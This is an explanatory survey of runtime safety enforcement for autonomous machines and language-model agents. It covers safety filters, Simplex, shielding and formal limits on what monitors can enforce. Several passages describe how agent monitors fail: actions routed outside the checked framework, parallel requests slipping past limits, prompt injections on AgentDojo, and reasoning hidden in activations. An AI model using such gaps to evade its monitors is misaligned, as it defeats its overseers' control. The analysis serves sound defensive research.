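# How far safety-enforcement techniques reach when they depend on a system's architecture, interfaces or internals

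## What safety enforcement needs from the system it guards

Safety enforcement techniques check what an autonomous machine or AI system is doing or about to do, and block or change any action that would break a safety rule. They were first developed in control engineering and are now also used in self-driving cars and in software agents built on language models. Engineers have reinvented them many times, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, so they go by many names, including safety filtering, sandboxing and emergency braking. On F-16 fighters, for instance, a system called Auto GCAS calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up without waiting for the pilot.

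Enforcement techniques differ in what they require of the system they guard. Some need access only to the commands sent to the motors. Others need the software to be divided into parts in a particular way, or need access to the numbers inside a neural network. A technique's reach is the range of systems on which it works, and the more the technique requires, the narrower that range is.

### Enforcement, training and testing

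Training makes a system safer by changing the system itself. A developer adjusts the weights of a neural network, the stored numbers that determine its output, until it tends to behave well, but this adds no separate check on the system's actions when it acts. Testing before release samples the system's behaviour in situations the testers choose, without changing the system. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a design can never reach a bad state. Testing and verification both finish before the system is put to use, and *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) gives the usual reason for wanting something more: autonomous systems are so complex, and their surroundings so uncertain, that complete verification is often infeasible.

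Enforcement works with the system as it is and handles its actions one at a time. This makes reach more important for enforcement than for training. Developers train their own models, but an enforcement technique often comes from someone else, who must fit it to a system that was not designed for it.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes runtime verification, which flags a violation, from runtime adaptation, which may let the violation happen and then repair the damage, and from enforcement, which suppresses or inserts actions so that the violation never occurs. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that enforcement requires an architecture in which the monitor can intercept the offending instruction. His example is a monitor inside a robot's messaging software that drops any message that breaks the specification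 before another part of the robot can act on it. If the monitor only read a copy of the messages, it could report violations but not prevent them.

### Seeing, acting in time, and having something else to do

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a typical safety filter as having a monitor that scores the risk of the current state and the intended action, a fallback policy, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes over. Hobbs and colleagues write the filter as a function that takes the system's state, *x*, and the main controller's desired command, *u*_des, and returns the command that is actually sent, *u*_act. In the simplest version, *u*_act is *u*_des if *u*_des is safe, and a backup controller's command otherwise.

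The monitor, then, needs the relevant facts, and these are usually more than the safety rule mentions. Take the rule that a car must not hit a wall. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule, but no braking will save it. In the simplified car that Hobbs and colleagues analyse, which can brake at one unit of deceleration, the state is safe only if

*v*² ≤ 2*d*,

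where *v* is the speed towards the wall and *d* the distance to it. The rule is about distance alone. The monitor also needs the speed, and its designer must know how hard the car can brake. If the system does not expose one of these quantities, the monitor has to estimate it or go without. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put the general point in terms of interfaces: a monitor can establish that a safety condition has failed only if the relevant state reaches it through some interface at run time. Some conditions depend on hidden physical states or on future behaviour, and no interface will supply those directly.

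The technique must also act in time. At 100 miles per hour the car covers its two feet in about fourteen milliseconds, so braking had to start long before. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target that was right when the computation began can be out of date by the time the robot moves. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties take too much computation to evaluate within the time a physical system allows. There is more time to check a software agent's actions, but the check on a bank transfer, for example, must still finish before the money leaves.

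Finally, enforcement needs a safe action to substitute for an unsafe one. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its designers precompute circles in which it can loiter. A spacecraft may have a set of safe orbits. A software agent can often refuse the action or ask the user. That is easy and usually harmless, although an agent that halts halfway through moving files between two servers may leave neither copy complete. Because the safe alternative depends on the system, a technique moved to a different system may need a different fallback.

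In formal theory, these needs become exact conditions on what a monitor can observe and control, but whether an actual system meets them depends on how it was built.

### Dependence on architecture

Architecture is how a system is divided into parts and how those parts pass information to each other. In a modular self-driving system, for example, separate programs do separate jobs and exchange messages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual sequence: perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning produces a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

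A checker placed between a self-driving car's planner and controller, such as the research tool REDriver, can read the planned path, compare it with the traffic rules and the predicted movements of other cars, and change it before the car follows it. This technique depends on the system's architecture because it needs a separate planner and controller, with a readable path passing between them.

An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. In its plainest form, it gives a safety checker no list of pedestrians and no path to inspect. For example, *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a design called CIL that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level instruction directly to a driving action. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026)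 stresses that many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space, and that many output a path rather than a steering angle. A checker that needs only a path may work on a system that outputs one. A checker that also needs named objects with positions and speeds may not, because the network's intermediate results need not take that form. Whether a checker can work therefore depends on which quantities the system exposes and in what form, which the label "end-to-end" does not specify.

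### Dependence on an interface

An interface is a point where signals or commands leave one part of a system and something else can read them or hold them back. The interface between a planner and a controller exists only because the system is divided into those two parts, while other interfaces remain after almost any change to the parts behind them.

Tool calls are the main example in language-model agents. A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools through an agent framework, such as LangChain or Microsoft's AutoGen. The model writes a structured request to run a program or service (the tool call), and the framework carries it out and returns the result to the model as input for its next step. A checker can inspect each request before the framework carries it out. It might hold back a command that deletes files, or ask the user to approve a money transfer, as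 in the example *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses to introduce its rule language for agents.

Such a checker does not need the model's weights, and a developer can replace the model without changing the checker. The framework must offer a place to intervene, often called a hook, and the agent's consequential actions must pass through that hook. Frameworks differ in where they place hooks and how they represent actions, so moving the checker to another framework usually requires an adapter, which is code that connects one enforcement technique to one particular system or framework.

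### Dependence on internals

A system's internals are its weights and other inner state, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. The internals that matter most for language models are activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful content. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to separate examples that have the property from those that don't. The surrounding software can then stop an answer when the probe's score crosses a threshold. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations.

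Both need access that most users of a model lack. A customer using a model through a company's online service typically receives text but no activations. Even someone who has the weights of two models cannot simply move a probe from one to the other, because the second may have layers of a different size, and the same position in its activations will generally represent something else.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It is an intermediate case because a monitor can read it without access to activations, but the model must still produce it, and the supplier may withhold it or replace it with a summary. A model may also reason in its activations without writing the reasoning down. This is called latent reasoning, and a text monitor cannot read it.

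### The claim that enforcement is independent of the controller

A serious objection to this emphasis on dependence is that, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a run time assurance mechanism is "entirely agnostic to the underlying structure of the primary controller", whether that controller is a human pilot or a neural network. They count this among its main advantages, since nobody has to verify the mechanism again each time the controller changes. They give good examples, such as the Robotarium, a robot laboratory that runs code submitted by outside users. It treats that code as a black box and adjusts the resulting commands so that the robots do not collide.

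The claim is correct about the controller but doesn't address the rest of the system. The Robotarium's operators own the robots, track their positions with a motion-capture system, have a simple model of how the robots move, and pass every command through their own filter. The filter can work without the controller's internals here because the operators control everything else. An outsider who wants to guard someone else's car or agent rarely has that control.

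Moving a safety check outwards, towards the system's final commands, tends to widen its reach but reduce its foresight, so the outermost position is not necessarily best. Every self-driving car has steering and brake commands, so a checker there would have a wide reach. But a single steering command, without the plan behind it, gives little indication of where the car is meant to be in three seconds. Zheng and colleagues propose designing systems with explicit intermediate representations that monitors can read, rather than opaque activations. This is sensible advice for new systems, but it doesn't help with existing ones.

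### How a technique fails to carry over

When engineers move a technique to a new system, they may first find that they cannot attach it. The signal it reads may not exist or may be inaccessible, or they may be able to read the signal but not block the system's actions. For example, a path checker cannot work on a network that turns images directly into steering commands, because the network produces no path to check. Some of these obstacles cannot be overcome, while others only take work. If the new system offers an equivalent hook in a different format, an adapter is enough, and engineers then have to settle who will write and maintain it.

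A technique may also be connected to a system but lack the information it needs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the user's son and the transfer is routine, but the same instruction might later send money to a new employee who is also called Bob. If the tool call contains just a name and an amount, a checker can stop the transfer in time but can't tell which Bob would receive it. Cars present the same difficulty. *Certified Control* (2021) contrasts automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to judge whether the car in front is too close, with monitors that use the car's full perception system. The radar-based monitor is simple but has a narrow view. Monitors that use full perception can distinguish far more situations, but the perception software is so complex that engineers are unlikely to be able to verify it.

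In the remaining case, the technique attaches and receives every input it expects, but its guarantee fails because the system no longer matches the assumptions behind it. Hobbs and colleagues state that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. In the wall example, if a wet road halves the car's braking, the condition *v*² ≤ 2*d* becomes *v*² ≤ *d*. A filter that still applies the old condition will let the car come within half the distance it now needs to stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a loss of friction as a change in the car's dynamics that may leave the boundary of the forbidden region unchanged. Guarantees based on measurement can lapse too. If a developer sets a probe's threshold on one version of a model and then trains the model further,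 the developer no longer knows the false-alarm rate.

Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. An engineer discovers a failure to attach at installation. Missing information tends to show up in testing as missed violations or needless interventions, if the tests cover the right cases. A lost guarantee may produce no visible sign, because the software runs as before and the logs look normal.

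### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can show that no monitor with access to only certain information about a system could enforce a particular rule, which no number of experiments could do. The result covers every system that satisfies the proof's assumptions, but the proof cannot show that a given car or agent satisfies them.

Experiments show that a technique worked on the systems the researchers tried. Results from one driving program or one agent framework are evidence of effectiveness but provide little evidence of reach. Gao and colleagues note that recorded data cannot capture how the world would have responded to the different actions an intervention produces, and that simulation can capture this only as well as it models the world. Experiments on language models avoid some of these problems because researchers can run the real model, but a result from a small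 open-weight model may not hold for a larger one behind a company's service.

Reviews and coverage counts come closest to measuring reach directly, because they record how many systems have a given control. But they count only controls that people have built or disclosed, and they do not distinguish a control that cannot be attached from one that nobody has tried to attach. Records from machines in service show enforcement working under real conditions over years, which laboratory studies cannot do. These records come only from machines whose makers or operators chose to install enforcement, so they are weak evidence about machines without it.

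## Theory: what a monitor can enforce from what it sees and controls

### Watching and halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps one at a time and halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. A safety property here is a rule that a program breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing it does can undo the violation. "Never enter the junction on red" is a safety property, but "always reach the hospital in the end" is not, even though a patient's safety may depend on it, because an ambulance that has not arrived may still arrive.

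The argument treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps, finite or infinite. The monitor has only the steps of the present run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares this run with others the program might have made. That excludes rules about information flow, since whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different. The program may also stop at any moment. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor cannot let them stand in the hope that later steps will repair the damage. And whenever the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Put together, these requirements give the definition of a safety property. With *P* the set of permitted runs and *σ*[..*i*] the first *i* steps of a run *σ*,

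*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation *τ*, *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P*.

Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the latter it halts the program at any attempt to send. He contrasts this with a rule for an online seller. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee that the seller provides it, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

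Schneider points out that the converse is false, since monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

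### Which actions the monitor can stop

Twelve years later, Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this exception into an exact condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide a system's actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule by halting the system if and only if three conditions hold: every violation comes about through an action the monitor can prevent, an algorithm can decide whether a run so far is still acceptable, and a system that has done nothing complies with the rule.

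Two of their examples involve a clock that sends the monitor a tick for each unit of time. One rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce it by observing failures and ticks and blocking logins. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor can't enforce this one because the violation occurs on a tick, which it can observe but not block. Both rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense.

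So the same rule can be enforceable on one system and unenforceable on another, even with the same monitor. For the file-reading rule, the monitor need only observe reads but must be able to stop sends. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) states the general requirement that a rule is enforceable only if the monitor can delete or control every action that might violate it. This is hard to achieve in a real program. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the monitor's definition of sending must include them all.

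Engineers can sometimes check in advance whether the available controls are enough to enforce a rule. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide this for any rule that a finite-state machine can express, though it may need a great deal of computation in the worst case. No algorithm can decide it in every case for rules that need a stack as memory, such as a requirement to undo an arbitrary number of steps in reverse order.

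### Suppressing and inserting actions

Halting a program is a crude response, and many real monitors do more. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models the monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take place. Its most powerful monitor, the edit automaton, can suppress an action without stopping the program and can insert actions of its own. The paper requires this monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

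The extra powers do not let a monitor enforce any more rules if it must pass each action of a valid run before it sees the next, and if the program might attempt any sequence of actions. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, give a short proof for monitors that can insert actions. Suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some run *τ* breaks it, but a longer run *τσ* obeys it. When the last action of *τ* arrives, no choice the monitor makes is right in every case. If it passes the action, the program may end there, and the monitor has allowed a violation. If it inserts something or halts the program, the program may have been about to continue with *σ*, and the monitor has altered a valid run.

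How much the editing powers add therefore depends on whether the monitor can delay actions. A monitor can hold back a doubtful series of actions, let the program carry on as though they had happened, and release them all once the series has become valid. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that edit automata can use this method to enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, provided a program that does nothing complies and a computer can decide whether any finite run is valid. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. These properties include every safety property, as well as transaction rules under which a half-finished transaction is invalid and a finished one is valid.

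The limits of this class depend on the system. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With one resource, the monitor can enforce the rule by withholding the opening until the closing arrives. With two, a program can run forever, always opening one before it closes the other. This obeys the rule, but after the start at least one resource is always open, so the monitor would never have a valid series of actions to release.

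Withholding an action also requires that the program be able to continue without the action's real effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the message should never have been sent. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the corresponding limit for language-model agents, using the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton would withhold the payment until the confirmation came. A gate in front of an irreversible tool call cannot do this. Nobody can recall the payment once it is sent, and blocking it spoils a valid run in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray concludes that these gates enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata, and that allowing them to substitute a safer action does not increase the set of rules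 they can enforce.

The model in a tool-using agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next, so most such agents are closer to Schneider's case than the phrase "edit automaton" suggests. An agent that edits a private copy of a code repository is a more favourable case, because the surrounding software can keep all its changes out of the shared version until they pass a check. To insert an action, a monitor must also be able to perform it, so it cannot insert one that needs a password or signing key it lacks.

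Knowledge of how a system was built can also expand what a monitor can enforce. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program must close all open resources before it exits, and a tool has already added the closing commands at every exit. A monitor that can only halt the program can then allow an open resource, because analysing the program beforehand has established that it will close the resource. An outsider guarding an agent driven by a neural network will seldom have a comparable guarantee, since the model can propose almost any sequence of actions that its tools allow.

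### When attaching the monitor limits the rules

These results take the stream of actions as given. In practice, someone has to change the system to produce it, and the changes can narrow the set of enforceable rules. Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, analyzed this for BIP, a framework for building systems from components that take some of their steps jointly. Their monitor lets the system take a step, checks the result against the rule and, if the rule is broken, rolls the system back to its previous state.

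To roll back a joint step, the monitor must be able to restore every component that took part. Instrumenting one component's step therefore requires instrumenting every step synchronised with it, including steps that touch nothing the rule mentions. The monitor may then receive the same event again when nothing relevant has changed, so it can enforce only safety properties that are stutter-invariant, meaning that their verdict stays the same however many times in a row an event repeats. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that a robot may spend at most two consecutive steps in a doorway, because a third "in the doorway" event could mean either that the robot stayed for another step or that some other component moved.

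The restriction comes from this kind of monitor and the way BIP synchronises components, so it is not a general limit on systems made of components, but it shows that access to a system's events can come with restrictions. Enforcement here also depends on being able to roll the system back. Charafeddine and colleagues used their tool to prevent deadlock in a standard puzzle about programs competing for shared resources, and to keep robots correctly placed on a map. Rollback can restore a saved position on a map in software, but it cannot undo the effects of a physical robot knocking something over.

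### When two histories look the same

Control over every action is useless if the monitor lacks the facts to judge them. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states exactly when a monitor's view is sufficient. Let *H* be the set of histories that can occur where the system is in use. For a history *τ* in *H*, let obs(*τ*) be what reaches the monitor and *b*(*τ*) the correct verdict. The view is sufficient if, for all *τ* and *τ*′ in *H*,

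obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ*′) ⇒ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′).

An exact monitor is a function *m* with *b*(*τ*) = *m*(obs(*τ*)) for every history *τ* in *H*. Ferrando proves that one exists if and only if histories that produce the same observations require the same verdict.

To prove this, first suppose an exact monitor exists. Its verdict depends only on the view, so two histories with the same view receive the same verdict. Since the monitor is exact, that verdict is correct for both, so the condition holds. Now suppose the condition holds. For each possible view, pick any history that produces it and let the monitor return the correct verdict for that history. By the condition, that verdict is also correct for every other history with the same view, so the monitor is exact.

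Suppose a monitor must stop a car from entering a junction on red, but receives only the car's speed and position, not the colour of the traffic light. The car makes 100 approaches at the same speed, 40 of them on red, and would drive through every time without intervention. All 100 approaches look the same to the monitor. If it lets the car through every time, it allows 40 violations. If it stops the car every time, it prevents all 40 but causes 60 needless stops. Stopping at random on half the approaches trades one error for the other, giving 20 violations and 30 needless stops on average. A better algorithm would not help, because the monitor has no information about the light's colour.

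Often a monitor's view is partly informative. Suppose the driving software tends to slow down a little before it runs a red light, so that the car is slow on 30 of the 40 red approaches and on 10 of the 60 green ones. A monitor that stops the car whenever it is slow will allow 10 violations and cause 10 needless stops. That is much better, though still not exact. Ray proves the general version for a single decision, assuming that the monitor's choices do not affect the information it receives. For each rate of missed violations, the information sets a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can go below. More information never raises that minimum, and lowers it only if it helps to distinguish violations from safe behavior.

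Ferrando's condition concerns only whether the monitor sees enough to determine the verdict, not whether anyone knows how to compute it or can do so in time. Whether the condition holds also depends on *H*. On a test track without traffic lights, speed and position may be all the monitor needs, but the same monitor fails once the car goes into town. Engineers can fix this by giving the monitor its own camera and a program that recognises traffic lights. The monitor then no longer depends on the driving software to report the colour, but it does depend on the recognition program to identify it correctly.

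In a controlled test of an agent workflow, Ferrando's own monitoring software made both kinds of error. The agent made eight requests to send reports about technical incidents, six of them unsafe and two legitimate. With a full view, the monitors blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the two legitimate ones. Ferrando then removed the label that tied each approval to its incident. The monitors could no longer tell which incident an approval was for, and one unsafe report went out. When he restored the labels but hid the channel that carried the approvals, the monitors blocked both legitimate reports. The test is too small to estimate error rates, but an exact monitor is impossible if even two histories look the same to it and require different decisions.

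Even dropping events that seem irrelevant can leave a monitor without the information it needs to enforce a rule. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If someone filters out diagnostic events to save time, the monitor counts fewer events since the last approval and can accept an approval that is too old.

### From a correct verdict to prevention

A monitor's correct verdict prevents nothing unless the system enforces it. Ferrando sets out four conditions that together guarantee prevention. Every effect must pass through a checkpoint. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that the monitor checks each request against what has actually happened. The monitor must reject every unsafe request while the system waits for its verdict. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, must block the requested effect.

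Let *L* be the set of safe sequences of effects, which includes the empty sequence and every prefix of a safe sequence. At the start, no effects have completed, so the completed sequence is empty and in *L*. Suppose the completed sequence *u* is in *L* and the system requests an effect *x*. If the monitor rejects *x*, the sequence is still *u*. If the system releases *x*, the conditions guarantee that *ux* is in *L*. By induction, the completed sequence is always safe. This proof is elementary, but it is useful because it identifies what a system must provide.

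A system breaks the checkpoint condition if it can act without going through the monitor. A program with direct access to a hardware device can do this, and so can an agent that calls a tool outside the checked framework or delegates part of its task to a remote agent. An agent with command-line access is a common case, because it can often send data out by several routes, and a check on its email tool covers only one of them.

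Systems that act in parallel break the requirement that each approved action take effect before the monitor checks the next one. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 100 dollars a day to any one recipient and has transferred nothing that day. If it requests two 60-dollar transfers to the same person at the same moment, the monitor checks each against a total of zero, approves both, and the recipient gets 120 dollars. Several agents sharing one account can produce the same result. Recording events in the right order does not solve this, as Ferrando notes, because checking an action and releasing it have to be one indivisible operation.

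A monitor may fail to reject an unsafe candidate because it can't see enough, as with the traffic light, or because the rule depends on meaning. Ray's example of the second is a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A program can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide whether the text contains personal information. Enforcement also fails when the system doesn't wait for the verdict.

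The last condition fails where the checkpoint can only report, as with a notification sent after a tool has started. It also fails where the operator has configured the system to continue if the monitor crashes or takes too long. Machines with momentum are a deeper problem because the induction assumes that a blocked request changes nothing, and Ray's theorem likewise assumes that a block has no external effect. Those assumptions are reasonable for an unsent email, but a car at speed keeps moving when the monitor withholds a command. Enforcement there needs a substitute action and equations of motion to predict its result.

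### Refusing when unsure

A monitor with an insufficient view can still be safe if it refuses whenever it is unsure, provided that refusing is harmless in that system. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement conservative when a monitor keeps soundness but gives up transparency, and they observe that such a monitor can enforce any property, for example by never letting the program do anything. Schneider makes the same point about enforcing a stricter rule than the one intended, which in the limiting case forbids every run. The traffic-light monitor can achieve zero violations, but only by making 60 needless stops.

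How much useful work is lost in practice depends on how often the monitor is unsure. Ray measured this loss with a small language-model agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to hijack an agent while it works on ordinary tasks. Without a gate, 45 of 949 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3 per cent, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and Ray could not establish that this gate had reduced successful attacks. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so the effect on a more capable agent could be quite different.

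Ray also tried to set thresholds for 23 automated judges so that each would provably miss no more than 5 per cent of harmful requests. For every judge, the procedure produced a rule that blocks everything. Much of this is due to the small sample. The test set contained 35 harmful requests, and only half of them were available for setting each threshold, which is too few to certify a 5 per cent miss rate even for a perfect judge. A developer with little data about a new system would face the same problem, and the only certified option would be to refuse everything.

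Blocking a request can also change how the agent and the monitor behave afterwards. In paired reruns of 389 tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 that succeeded only with it, which he attributes to the agent behaving differently after a block. Ferrando describes a monitor that checks whether an agent has ever made an unapproved request. After the first such request, the answer stays yes even though the monitor blocked the request, so a system that blocks on every yes will reject all later requests, including approved ones. The remedy is to judge each new request against the effects that actually occurred, while keeping the blocked attempt in the log.

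Blocking actions can also improve performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark where checks before each action raised the number of tasks an agent completed, because the blocked actions would have corrupted stored data and made the task unrecoverable. Those checks were deterministic tests of explicit policies. Blocking lowers performance when a monitor refuses actions without the facts to judge them, so a monitor with those facts makes fewer and better-justified refusals.

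When a rule requires action, a monitor cannot ensure compliance by refusing every doubtful request. For example, it will eventually violate a rule against keeping users waiting. Similarly, a car that brakes at a green light obeys the rule about red lights, but the driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

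## Theory: guarantees that assume a model of the system

Control engineers use a model to predict what a machine will do after a monitor blocks or changes a command. The model may be a set of equations or a simpler list of what can happen next. Simplex, shielding, enforcement with hybrid automata and control barrier functions all use a model to find a set of states in which the system can always be kept, and then replace any command that would take it outside that set. The proofs hold however the main controller chooses its commands, but they rely on many assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, which limit where these methods apply.

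### Switching to a backup controller in time

The Simplex architecture runs two controllers side by side. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands until recovery is about to become impossible, and then gives control to the backup.

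*Certified Control* explains that to find the switching point, a designer first defines the safe states, which exclude outcomes such as collisions. The recovery region is a smaller set of these states, from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The module switches to the backup at the edge of that region.

The proof is an induction over control steps. Suppose the system is in the recovery region. The module lets the advanced controller's command through only if the model predicts that the system will stay in the region until the next step. Otherwise the backup acts, and it keeps the system in the region by the definition of the region. Either way the system is still in the region at the next step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the system starts in the region, that the module knows the system's true state, that the model covers every way the system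 can respond, and that the module always decides in time.

De Niza, Andersson and Moreno applied similar reasoning in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* to a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. Their enforcer turns the drone back when its distance from the fence is no more than the distance it can fly in one control period plus the distance it drifts before a correction takes hold. If those distances are 1 m and 2 m, the enforcer acts at 3 m. If a heavier load makes the drone drift 4 m instead, it could end up 2 m outside the fence even though the enforcer worked as specified.

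In the real experiment, the enforcer checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and de Niza and colleagues could never guarantee a maximum running time for it. They added a timer that sends a hover command just before each deadline if the solver has not answered, and this kept the drone inside the fence when the solver was slow. The enforcer also got the drone's position from six motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, so it would need another trustworthy source elsewhere.

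A strict Simplex design confines the system to the region the backup controller can handle. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets the main controller leave that region if it can provide a series of commands that leads back. The assurance software simulates the series first and stores it in case the main controller later fails to provide another. This works only if the main controller can output its intended commands several steps ahead, so a network that outputs a single steering command at a time would need an additional planner.

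### Shielding a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so the agent will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a "shield", computed in advance, that blocks those actions during training and afterwards.

An engineer writes the safety rule as a small state machine that follows the agent's actions and observations and enters an error state when the rule is broken. A second state machine, the abstraction, describes how the environment might respond to each action. It can be very coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the agent chooses the next action. It then finds every winning state, meaning every state from which the agent can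 avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the game in winning states. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a bad action after the agent has chosen it.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its inflow valve delivers between 1 and 2 litres per second and, once opened or closed, must stay that way for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. The agent may have no information about these limits and may only be learning to heat the water efficiently.

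The proof is that from every winning state, at least one action leads to another winning state whatever the environment does, so the shield can always permit an action and the game never reaches the error. But this covers only environments that behave as the abstraction allows. If someone fits a valve that delivers 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. The construction also counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, because no strategy can account for behaviour that the engineer ruled out. The shield therefore stops restricting the agent altogether once it observes a departure.

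Engineers can guard against a wrong model by using a more cautious abstraction, but the shield then blocks more actions. If they know only that the inflow is at most 5 litres per second, the shield has to forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 84 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield never blocks more than its abstraction requires, so needless blocking comes from what the engineers don't know about the environment.

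### Rules about continuous time

The tank's shield works in one-second steps, which is too coarse for some rules. A car closing on another at 5 metres per second can be 12 m behind it at one check and 7 m behind at the next. If the rule requires a gap of at least 10 m, the car breaks it between the checks.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* bases its enforcer on a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as accelerating, cruising and braking. Each mode has differential equations for quantities such as speed and distance, and a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. At each clock tick, the enforcer reads the current state and the controller's command, and lets the command through if the automaton permits it. It then uses the equations to calculate how the quantities will change before the next tick. If a condition would fail before then,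 the enforcer inserts a command at the moment it is needed.

In the paper's simulation, a car starts 95 m behind another and must stay more than 10 m away, but its faulty controller keeps issuing acceleration commands. Without the enforcer, the car breaks this rule. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, suppresses another at 9 seconds, and inserts a deceleration at 10.67 seconds, between two ticks. After 15 seconds, the gap is still 55 m. The enforcer takes under 5 milliseconds per event on average, which is fast enough for one check per second.

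The guarantee requires that from every permitted state some command leads to another permitted state. The enforcer must also compute which states the equations can reach. Algorithms can do this exactly only for restricted classes of hybrid automata, so the method covers only systems whose behaviour fits one of those classes. The simulation also assumes that the car in front holds a constant 50 km/h. The automaton's limits depend on this assumption because they come from a safe-speed formula that includes the front car's speed. At a gap of 20 m, the formula allows about 18 m/s behind a car doing 50 km/h, but only 11 m/s behind a stationary one. The paper leaves noisy sensors and tests on physical hardware to future work.

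### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions replace the search through states with one inequality. The designer chooses a safety measure *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. Close to it, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which requires only that *h* not decrease at the boundary. The newer inequality applies throughout the safe set, so a filter can use it to correct commands before the system gets to the edge.

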